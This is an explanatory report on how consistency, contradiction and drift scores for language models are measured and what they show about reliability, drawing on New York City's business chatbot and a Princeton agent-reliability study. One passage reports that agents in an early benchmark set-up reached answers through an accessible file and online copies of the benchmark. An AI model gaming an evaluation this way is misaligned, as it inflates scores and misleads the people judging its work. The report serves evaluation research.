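# Consistency and drift scores as evidence of reliability in deployed language models

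## What stability scores measure and what they are taken to show

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Developers, auditors and buyers therefore measure how much a model's behaviour varies. They ask it one question many times and count how often the answer changes, search its decisions for pairs that conflict, or rerun an old test on a new version. A stability score is any number that summarises this variation. People often take a good score as evidence that the model is reliable, meaning that they can depend on it at work. This inference can be wrong. Most of the tools for checking it come from psychology, where researchers have argued for about a century over what conclusions a test score supports.

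### The New York City business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City opened a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Some months later The Markup (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, asked it whether landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. New York requires them to, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. One reporter got the right answer, but when ten staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. Quartz, another news site, then asked a similar question about rental assistance and got the right answer.

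The bot also made mistakes on topics other than housing. It told reporters that a business could take its workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which the law forbids, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city kept the bot running for almost two more years. It had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026, after a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

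Critics faulted the bot for inconsistency and for inaccuracy, and it is easy to run the two complaints together. Suppose the city's engineers had cured only the inconsistency. Of the eleven answers that The Markup reported to the voucher question, ten agree, so 45 of the 55 possible pairs match, or 82 per cent. Bringing the eleventh into line would lift that figure to 100 per cent and would remove the only correct answer in the set. A perfectly consistent chatbot could have told every landlord in the city to break the law. (Eleven answers are an anecdote and no controlled sample, and the bot may have changed between the first answer and the other ten. The arithmetic is the same for any set like it.)

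The inconsistency was even useful, because a landlord who heard both answers would have known that one of them was wrong. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Consistency in Language Models*, a research review, that inconsistent output can lead users to read it more critically and seek confirmation elsewhere.

### Consistency, contradiction and drift

Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer or outcome when someone repeats an identical task. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) includes a clear example of inconsistency. When the auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again.

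A contradiction rate is the share of comparable pairs of decisions that cannot both be right. A "yes" and a "no" on vouchers would count towards it, but the trash example would not, because a refusal and an answer make no conflicting claims about trash.

Drift is a change in behaviour over time, either between dates or versions of a service or during one long task. A tester with only a few answers can hardly tell drift from run-to-run variation. Days after its first report, The Markup asked the bot a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent twice more, word for word. Both replies differed sharply from the one the lawyer had received, and one contained disclaimers that the reporters had never seen from the bot before. The reporters suspected that the bot was undergoing changes, and they may well have been right, but an unchanged bot could also have given three different replies. Distinguishing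 between these explanations requires asking the question several times on each date and checking whether the distribution of answers has changed.

Researchers use "consistency" more loosely than these definitions suggest, and Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of it. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question, others that its statements obey rules of logic, and others that a summary agrees with its source document, which is close to accuracy. Two products advertised as consistent may therefore have been tested for quite different things.

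All of these scores are supposed to indicate dependability, which is how far a system does what its users need, without serious failure, in actual use. Researchers cannot measure dependability directly, so they need a criterion, an outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as errors that experts have verified or incidents after release. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so a score that is valid for one use may not be valid for another. For example, a run-to-run consistency score might be good evidence that two customers with the same claim will get the same decision, but poor evidence that the decision follows company policy.

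### Two things called reliability

In engineering and ordinary speech, a reliable model behaves the same way each time, or works each time. In psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, reliability is a property of the score, which is reliable if it comes out the same when someone measures again. Calling this second property "score reliability" makes it less likely to be confused with the first.

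Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the psychometric ideas to language models. To estimate test-retest reliability, a researcher gives the same test to the same subjects twice and correlates the two sets of scores. To estimate parallel-forms reliability, the researcher gives a second version of the test with equivalent items, which for a language model means prompts reworded without changing their meaning. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" in a prompt became "(A)". The New York auditors found the same weakness in the chatbot, which gave no useful information when asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but replied in detail when asked about a "5 year old kid". A consistency score from one set of wordings may therefore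 be a poor guide to how a model will respond to another set.

A model can answer inconsistently and still get nearly the same consistency score each time it is tested. If a chatbot answers yes or no at random, and is asked the same 1,000 questions twice, its two sets of answers will agree on about half. Repeating the test a week later will usually give a figure within about three points of 50 per cent. A consistent model's score can also vary widely if the test is short. In a test of only five questions, a model that repeats itself on 95 per cent of questions will score 100 per cent roughly three times in four and 80 per cent or less otherwise.

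A test that gives repeatable scores for one model can still be unreliable in the psychometric sense, which depends on how much the subjects differ. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Suppose a consistency test has random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Its reliability is above 0.97 among models whose true consistency has a standard deviation of 10 points, but falls to 0.5 if that standard deviation is only 1.6 points, because half of the variance in observed scores is then noise. A buyer choosing among close competitors is nearer to the second case.

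### Why repetition reveals only part of the error

Let $X$ be a model's answer, which varies from run to run, and let $\theta$ be the right answer, which does not. The distance between them on any run has two parts: how far this answer lies from the model's own average, and how far that average lies from the truth. Square the sum of the two parts and average over runs. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out, and what remains is

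$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (E[X]-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The left side is the mean squared error, and the right side is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Someone who repeats a question without knowing the right answer, $\theta$, can estimate the variance but not the bias, because only the bias depends on $\theta$ of these two terms.

For the voucher question, let a correct answer score 1 and a wrong answer 0, so that the right value is 1. If the error rate is $e$, the squared bias is $e^2$ and the variance is $e(1-e)$, which add up to $e$. With ten wrong answers out of eleven, the error rate is 0.909, made up of 0.826 of squared bias and 0.083 of variance. A bot that was right ten times and wrong once would have an error rate of 0.091 but the same variance. A stability score based only on repeated answers would therefore be the same for both bots, and only somebody who knows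 New York housing law could tell which one was usually right.

By the same algebra, the error rate on a yes-or-no question with one right answer can be no lower than the share of the minority answer. A bot that splits evenly must be wrong half the time, and we can tell this without any legal knowledge. As the minority share shrinks, so does the minimum error rate, until at perfect agreement the error rate is either zero or one. Disagreement therefore shows that a model makes errors, but a model that always gives the same answer may be making the same error every time. Such an error is systematic, and some engineers call it a silent semantic failure when the answer is also fluent and triggers no warning.

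The algebra does not determine how large the bias is in practice. A consistency score would be a decent guide to accuracy if most of a model's mistakes varied each time a question was asked, because answers that recur would then usually be right, but a bad guide if the model mostly repeated the same mistakes. The mix of mistakes depends on the model and the questions, and can only be determined by comparing the model's answers with known ones.

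### A ceiling on prediction

Noise in the measurements limits what any stability score could predict, however sound the idea behind it. Suppose a researcher has a stability score for each of many models and a count of incidents for each after release. Both figures contain random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the spread of each measure and contribute nothing to the association between them. The observed correlation $r_{xy}$ therefore equals the correlation between the true values multiplied by $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the score and of the criterion. As no true correlation can exceed 1,

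$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

If a stability score has a reliability of 0.5 and an incident count has a reliability of 0.4, the researcher should expect a correlation no higher than about 0.45, the square root of 0.5 × 0.4. This limit applies even if true stability completely determines true incident rates. The score would therefore account for at most a fifth of the variation in recorded incidents.

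Doubling the length of the stability test with questions of the same quality would raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.67, by the Spearman–Brown formula. This would raise the ceiling on the correlation between the stability score and the incident count from 0.45 to 0.52. Even a perfectly reliable stability score would raise the ceiling only to 0.63, because the incident count would still be just as noisy.

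In this example, an observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true correlation of about 0.67 (0.3 divided by 0.45), so it does not show that stability matters little. A high ceiling does not show that two measures are related, since both can be perfectly repeatable and still have no connection. The formula assumes independent errors. If the same automated grader judges both the consistency test and the incidents, its errors will affect both figures and can inflate the correlation. In a sample of a dozen models, chance alone can push the observed correlation above the ceiling.

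Criteria from live services can be very rough, as the New York audit shows. The city claimed over 95 per cent accuracy for the chatbot. The Comptroller's auditors recalculated the August 2025 figures over all the questions that users had asked and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. On user complaints the two sides were further apart. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The city divided complaints by all responses and reported about 2.25 per cent; the auditors divided by the people who gave a rating and reported 71 per cent. More data would not resolve that dispute, which is over what the criterion should be. The city's weekly report for August also recorded no inconsistent responses, the auditors wrote, although their own repeated questions had turned some up. (The audit is not wholly clear here, since it elsewhere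 lists "inconsistent or inaccurate responses" among the issues in the city's July and August reports.)

### From stable to dependable

Inferring from a good stability score that a product is dependable takes two steps. The first is from the model's stability in tests to the correctness of its answers, and the second is from that correctness to the conclusion that people can depend on the model in use.

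There is a serious case for caring about consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton paper that proposes twelve reliability metrics, notes that variance is a liability in safety-critical engineering. Flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond the same way every time, because a good average is little help when nobody can predict which occasion will go badly. The paper gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. The customers it turns away have a grievance whatever the refund policy is, and users and operators cannot plan around an erratic tool. The paper argues that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks is easier to manage than one with a 60 per cent chance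 on every task.

The last argument is that a stable system can be dependable even if it is often wrong, because people can learn where it fails and avoid using it for those tasks. That is true, but someone has to find the failures first, and repeating the same question will not reveal them. If the city had known that its bot consistently got vouchers wrong, it could have blocked the subject. But it would have needed a housing lawyer to discover the errors, no matter how many times it ran the same question.

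The engineering precedent also involves more than consistency. Rabanser and colleagues report that certification in these industries requires consistent behaviour, limits on the severity of failures, and predictable degradation under stress. The US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours limits failures directly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could set minimum consistency and safety thresholds before an agent moves from pilot to production, but they warn against treating reliability metrics as sufficient for deployment. Consistency is also not always necessary, since they note that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well and serve its users badly. They also concede that a model with perfect accuracy would be trivially consistent, but the chain of inference relies on the converse, treating consistency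 as evidence of accuracy.

Researchers test the first link by repeating questions with known answers and checking whether a model's steadiest answers are right more often, or whether steadier models make fewer mistakes. Even fully successful results would not establish the second link, because live users ask different questions in different words. When the city reviewed 48 user questions that its chatbot should have answered, it found that the bot had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. Testing the second link requires comparing test results with what happened after release. A study that correlated stability scores with later incidents would test the whole chain at once, though a weak result would not show which link had failed. Drift measurements indicate whether the system now in use still behaves like the one that earlier studies tested, and so whether any of their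 evidence still applies.

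## Repeating the same task: how run-to-run consistency is scored

To score run-to-run consistency, a tester fixes a task and the settings, has the model attempt the task $K$ times, decides which results count as the same, and combines the comparisons into one number. The reporters who asked New York's chatbot the voucher question eleven times did a rough version of this. Each step involves a choice, and some choices can change the score more than switching models would.

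### Why identical requests get different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Identical requests at temperature zero still often produce different replies, even though this method has no random step.

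The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token. Usually the most likely token is the same whatever the order of addition. But when two tokens are almost tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a tiny numerical difference can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

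The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded that the main cause of the variation is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size (quoted on the programmer's blog Willison, 2025). The company argued that engineers were mostly wrong to blame graphics chips, which run many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

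Thinking Machines Lab then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (zhu-weijie, 2025), a short summary of the post, reports that sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different replies with the ordinary kernels and only one with the new kernels. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company's first version reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, later cut the loss to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, in which the server generates text in the usual way, verifies it, and redoes any part that fails the check. The overhead then falls mainly on requests that need identical outputs.

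A vendor can therefore make a model's outputs identical from run to run, but there is no reason to expect this to make them more accurate. Suppose that a model gets each of 1,000 questions right nine times in ten, and that rounding alone determines which times. Fixing the order of addition makes the model repeat the same answer to each question on every run. Unless the chosen order happens to favour correct answers, about 900 of the repeated answers will be right and about 100 wrong, so accuracy stays at about 90 per cent while consistency becomes perfect. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the variance has become squared bias. Numerical settings can also affect accuracy. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, the number and type of chips, and numerical precision changed the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding. If a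 vendor fixes those settings, any errors they cause will recur on every run.

Results can vary for further reasons when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. If a website changes between two runs, the agent may fail the second time only because of that change, but the failure will still lower its consistency score.

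A tester also has to decide whether to remove randomness that users will encounter. Testing at temperature zero makes it easier to find the cause of a change, but if the product runs at a higher temperature, its users will see more variation than the tester did.

### What counts as the same answer

Under the strictest rule, two replies count as the same only if every character matches. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, applied this rule to two small models, with 20 or 30 runs per prompt. She measured variation between runs, which she calls "drift", by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which she ran on a single chip. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.99 for both, meaning that almost every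 run produced a different reply.

The local model's variation is puzzling because Nicholson ran the model with a batch size of one and fixed random seeds. Other customers' requests cannot have caused the variation, and the study does not establish what did.

Her measure also doesn't show how often the model's output changes, although she takes the 0.24 to mean that the model produced a different output about a quarter of the time. In 30 runs, 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct replies. With that same fraction, two randomly chosen runs would differ 37 per cent of the time if the model gave one reply 24 times and six others once each, but 89 per cent of the time if it gave all seven about equally often. The measure also cannot reach zero, since a model that never changes its reply still produces one distinct reply in 30 runs.

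Exact matching treats a harmless rewording as a change. Nicholson describes a pair of measures by Atil and colleagues that keep the two apart, one for agreement in the full text and one for agreement in the answer. The second is straightforward for multiple-choice questions. For a paragraph of advice, somebody has to decide whether two versions mean the same thing, and if that somebody is another language model, its own inconsistency enters the score. (Tests that reword the question rather than compare rewordings of the answer measure something else again.)

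The loosest common rule compares only whether each attempt succeeded. It works well for agents, whose runs rarely match word for word, but it treats all failures alike. An agent that should refund $50 but refunds $40, $75 and $300 on three attempts scores as perfectly consistent, because all three attempts failed.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and their Princeton colleagues use the success-or-failure rule for their main measure, outcome consistency. Let an agent attempt each task $K$ times, and let $\hat p_t$ be the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues give each task the score

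$$c_t = (2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

and outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

The formula is easier to understand through pairs of runs. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and its runs are independent, two runs disagree when the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse. The probability of this is $2p(1-p)$. Doubling it and subtracting from 1 gives

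$$1-4p(1-p) = 1-4p+4p^2 = (2p-1)^2.$$

Outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the rate at which pairs of runs disagree. The rate is doubled so that scores run from 0 to 1, since two runs can disagree at most half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a disagreement rate of 0.18 and scores 0.64, which is lower than most people would expect. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, because its runs never disagree.

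With few runs, the score comes out too high. The observed success rate $\hat p$ scatters around the true rate $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/K$, and squaring turns that scatter into a positive error:

$$E[(2\hat p-1)^2] = (2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

If an agent succeeds half the time, its true score is 0, but its average score from five runs is 4 × 0.25 / 5, or 0.2. Five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure, so the agent always looks a little more consistent than it is. Multiplying the observed score by $K$, subtracting 1, and dividing by $K-1$ corrects this bias. An observed 0.70 from five runs becomes 0.625. The bias shrinks the differences between agents without changing their expected order, so it does little harm when every agent gets five runs. It matters when a buyer compares one vendor's score from five runs with another's from fifty.

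Five runs also usually miss rare failures. An agent that fails a task one time in a hundred will succeed on all five attempts 95 per cent of the time and get full marks for that task. In live use, with thousands of such requests a day, it would fail dozens of times.

An early preprint of the Princeton paper used a faulty version of the formula, and some published discussion may still rely on the preprint's figures. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. When each run can only succeed or fail, only one variance is possible at a given success rate, so the ratio could never show partial consistency. The preprint's variance estimate was also slightly too high, which pushed the score below zero, and the software then clipped it to zero. A task with four successes in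 five runs therefore scored 0, the same as a task with three. The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, and gives the two tasks scores of 0.36 and 0.04.

The correction makes the score depend on accuracy in a way that is easy to overlook. Averaging over tasks gives

$$C_{\text{out}} = (2\bar p-1)^2+4\,\mathrm{Var}(p_t),$$

where $\bar p$ is the agent's average success rate and the variance is taken across tasks. The second term cannot be negative, so accuracy sets a minimum for consistency. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts can score anything from 0 to 1. One that succeeds on a sixth of them cannot score below 0.44, and neither can one that succeeds on five-sixths. Very bad agents and very good ones start with an advantage over mediocre ones.

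To calculate outcome consistency, a tester must know which attempts succeeded. The same runs therefore also give accuracy, so there is little reason to report consistency in its place. Outcome consistency is a useful addition to accuracy because it shows whether failures fall on the same tasks each time.

### Success on every run

A different score, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this is $p^k$, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. An airline whose agent handles the same kind of refund for eight customers needs pass^8. Rabanser and colleagues credit the score to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 along with a customer-service test called τ-bench. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is useful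 to a programmer who can try several generated solutions and keep one that works.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose both succeed on 90 per cent of attempts. If the first has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 0.9. The table also includes two weaker agents.

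| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent chance on every task | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Even chance on every task | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.004 |
| Always fails | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent that always fails has the same outcome consistency score as the second agent, which is nearly always right, but its pass^8 is zero. pass^k is the safer measure for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a high value requires both accuracy and consistency. A low value could come from an agent that fails everything or one that fails unpredictably, and checking pass@k as well helps distinguish them. For the second agent in the table, both measures are 0.9 because repeated attempts change nothing, while for the first agent, pass@8 is almost 1 and far above pass^8.

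Estimating pass^k takes at least $k$ runs of each task, unless the tester assumes that runs are independent and extrapolates from fewer. Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if four out of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is 0.6, while 0.8 squared is 0.64.

Both measures depend on the grader. If the answer key for a refund task is wrong, an agent that handles the refund correctly on every run is scored as always failing.

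### The route and the cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. This matters to an auditor checking how an agent reached a decision, and to anyone paying for its computing time. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency in two ways. The distributional version compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The sequence version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer list. Each score is 1 minus the average difference across pairs of runs.

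Suppose a coding agent searches, opens a file, edits it and runs a test. On the next run, it runs the test first, then searches, opens the file and edits it. The mix of actions is identical, so distributional consistency is 1. Moving the test from the end to the beginning takes one deletion and one insertion in a list of four actions, so sequence consistency is 0.5.

Resource consistency measures how much an agent's use of resources such as time, money and calls to outside services varies between runs. For each resource, the Princeton team divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and take the exponential of minus that average, so an average ratio of 0.25 gives a score of 0.78. The paper gives the example of an agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make budgeting very hard.

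The overall consistency score is the equally weighted average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, so it can hide differences between them. On the Princeton tracker, the agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, has an above-average score for the consistency of its mix of actions, 0.86. It took similar steps each time but often got a different result.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

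Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

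Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the team set the temperature to zero so that any variation would come from something other than sampling, such as rounding and server load. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the team left those at their default settings. The paper classes six of the 15 models as reasoning models, and their scores may include ordinary sampling randomness. GAIA's live web pages and τ-bench's simulated customer could also add variation.

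The paper describes outcome consistency as low across all models and finds that even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Scores on the Princeton tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. After correcting for the five-run bias, this means that two attempts at the same task ended differently 28 per cent of the time at the lowest score and 8 per cent at the highest. Whether 8 per cent is low consistency depends on the job. It might be a nuisance in a research assistant whose user checks its answers, but for an airline it would mean that about one in twelve pairs of identical requests had one success and one failure.

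The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on only 16.7 per cent of attempts, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 was the fifth highest of the 15, behind only the four most accurate agents, which succeeded on 75 to 80 per cent. Agents with accuracies of 27.6 and 66.5 per cent tied at 0.69. Across all 15, the correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency is about 0.43, but it rises to 0.66 without the least accurate agent, which failed consistently. Fifteen agents are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and some of it is arithmetic, because the lowest possible consistency rises with accuracy once accuracy exceeds 50 per cent.

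The same agent scored 0.69 for overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness to disturbances, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The best agent scored 0.87. A buyer who saw only these two scores would be unlikely to guess that one agent completed three-quarters of its tasks and the other a sixth.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. That may be part of the reason, especially for trajectories. But smaller models also tend to have more tasks that they fail on every run, and each of those tasks gets the maximum score for outcome consistency. The results by difficulty on GAIA also fit this explanation. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, although the team had thought that medium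 tasks might vary the most, with agents reliably solving the easy ones and reliably failing the hard ones. Where consistency rose, consistent failure is the likely cause. Splitting the score into tasks that an agent always solves and tasks that it always fails would show whether it is.

When the team removed the flawed τ-bench tasks, accuracy improved significantly for all agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. This is expected, because the consistency score does not depend on whether answers are correct. An agent that gives the right answer five times is equally consistent whether the answer key is right or wrong.

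The paper reports that agents' trajectories contained similar types of action from run to run but in a varying order, which it calls a "what but not when" pattern. Only the size of this gap is informative, because an agent that repeats a sequence of actions also repeats the mix, and the paper's formulas never score the mix lower than the order. A change of order is not always a fault. For example, it may make no difference whether an agent looks up a customer's booking before or after the refund policy. Resource use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, and most models' costs became less predictable on the harder questions.

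The study acknowledges several limits. It covers two benchmarks, and each agent ran in a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, so a different scaffold might have produced different results. The τ-bench scores are fairly coarse because they are based on 26 tasks. If one task goes from five identical outcomes to a three–two split, outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04. The team also found that agents in its earlier GAIA set-up could reach the answers through a file in a directory they could open and through copies of the benchmark online. It closed these routes for the final version. An agent that can look up the answer will tend to succeed every time, so such a leak can inflate consistency as well as accuracy.

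Rabanser and colleagues argue that good scores are necessary for deployment, but give two reasons why they are not sufficient. Developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, and an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users do not share.

### A benchmark with little noise

Run-to-run variation is not always large. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether language models could write input files for particle-physics software. Its main suite has 28 tasks, each answered in a single reply without tools. Fixed code grades the replies, so grading adds no randomness. Singh and Vempati ran ten models five times each on their own workstation, using each model's default settings rather than setting the temperature to zero.

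The average score hardly changed from run to run. Its standard deviation across the five runs, averaged over the ten models, was 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model's count of passed tasks varied by more than three. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 231 (82.5 per cent) had the same outcome on all five runs.

The physics models look much steadier than the Princeton agents partly because the two studies report different measures. On Princeton's outcome consistency measure, a task with the same outcome in all five runs scores 1, a four–one split scores 0.36 and a three–two split scores 0.04. Since 82.5 per cent of the physics models' outcomes were unanimous, their average must lie between 0.83 and 0.89, about level with the best agents on the Princeton tracker. That is still good for small models at default settings, probably in large part because a single reply gives a model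 fewer chances to go off course than a long sequence of actions does.

The average was steadier than the individual outcomes because changes on different tasks partly cancelled out. About five tasks per model changed outcome at least once. If each flipped independently, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of roughly one task, close to the 0.94 that Singh and Vempati measured. A physicist could rely on the average to choose a model, but could not assume that a model that had written a particular file correctly would do so again.

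The paper uses its repeat runs mainly to check another result. When models filled in a structured form and ordinary software wrote the final file, passes on five matched tasks rose from 21 to 159 out of 210. Run-to-run noise is far too small to explain that increase, but the paper notes that it is large enough to make rankings meaningless between models that differ by only one or two passes. This is a sound use of a consistency score because it tests how far to trust a measurement, without assuming that consistent answers are correct.

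Many of the steady outcomes were probably failures. Across all 42 model set-ups in the benchmark, 306 of 336 attempts failed on the eight tasks that required the software's own syntax. A small coding model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, also attempted one of these tasks 100 times and failed every time. Its outcome consistency was therefore a perfect 1, even though its mistakes varied. By the paper's broader count, 58 of the 100 replies got some of the physics wrong or left it out, as well as breaking the format rules. The grading code in use at the time also required a particular directory name that the prompt never mentioned, so some of the 100 failures may have been the test's fault. The outcome consistency score doesn't capture the differences between mistakes or the possible grading errors.

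## Conflicting decisions: how contradiction rates are measured

A contradiction rate counts only pairs of decisions that cannot both be right. At least one decision in each pair must be wrong, so the rate sets a minimum on a model's error rate without an answer key. That minimum holds only if the decisions actually conflict, and several published rates include many pairs that don't.

### What counts as a contradiction

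The simplest contradiction occurs when a model gives opposite verdicts on identical text. Testers look for these by repeating a question and comparing the meaning of the answers. Customers rarely send identical messages, so testers also reword a question or rewrite a case in another style while keeping the facts the same. Opposite verdicts on two such versions are equally contradictory.

Answers to different questions can also conflict. A model might classify a contract as valid in one answer and treat it as void in another, which is a logical contradiction. It might also prefer supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A. Any two of these preferences are compatible, but all three together violate transitivity, so at least one is wrong if the suppliers have a true order. Testers of forecasting models similarly check whether probabilities are consistent with each other. A tester can also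 object to an answer, as a doubtful user might, and see whether the model reverses it.

Some differences only look like contradictions. "You must accept vouchers" and "refusing vouchers is illegal" are the same answer in different words. An airline's agent that denies a refund, then grants it when the customer sends a medical certificate, may have followed the policy both times. Two restaurant recommendations can differ without either being wrong, because the question has no single right answer.

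### What a contradiction rate proves

Suppose that a tester collects $M$ separate pairs of answers, and that the question behind each pair has one right answer. Two conflicting answers cannot both be right, so every conflicting pair contains at least one error. If the contradiction rate is $c$, there are at least $cM$ errors among the $2M$ answers, and the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \ge \frac{cM}{2M} = \frac{c}{2}.$$

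With 1,000 pairs and a contradiction rate of 20 per cent, 200 pairs conflict, so at least 200 of the 2,000 answers, or 10 per cent, are wrong. The other 800 pairs agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one answer in each conflicting pair is wrong, so there could be anywhere from 200 to 1,800 errors, an error rate of 10 to 90 per cent. Where more than two answers are possible, both answers in a conflicting pair can be wrong, and the error rate could be as high as 100 per cent. Even with a contradiction rate of zero, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

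The New York chatbot gave eleven answers about vouchers, and ten of the 55 pairs conflict. The formula guarantees only that at least one answer was wrong. In fact, ten were wrong, the most that this contradiction rate allows.

Halving the contradiction rate gives a valid minimum error rate only if each answer appears in the same number of pairs. Suppose a tester compares nine rewordings with one original, and the model gets the original wrong and all nine rewordings right. Every pair conflicts, so the calculation would give a minimum error rate of 50 per cent, although only one answer in ten is wrong.

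Calculating a model's minimum error rate from its contradictions requires the share of answer pairs that conflict. Many studies instead report the share of questions on which a model gave more than one answer, which grows with the number of attempts. A model with a 5 per cent chance of giving the minority answer on each attempt will give mixed answers to about 10 per cent of questions in two attempts and 64 per cent in twenty, while the share of conflicting pairs stays near 10 per cent. One dissenting answer in twenty proves only that at least one of the twenty is wrong, so mixed answers to half the questions in a twenty-attempt test prove only that the error rate is at least 2.5 per cent.

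### Rewording a question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual-knowledge benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks, and gave every version to 13 models. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, following hints such as reordering the clauses or adopting a formal tone. The team discarded any version that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining version asked for the same information as the original, and a second model checked that the two implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automated checks on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark.

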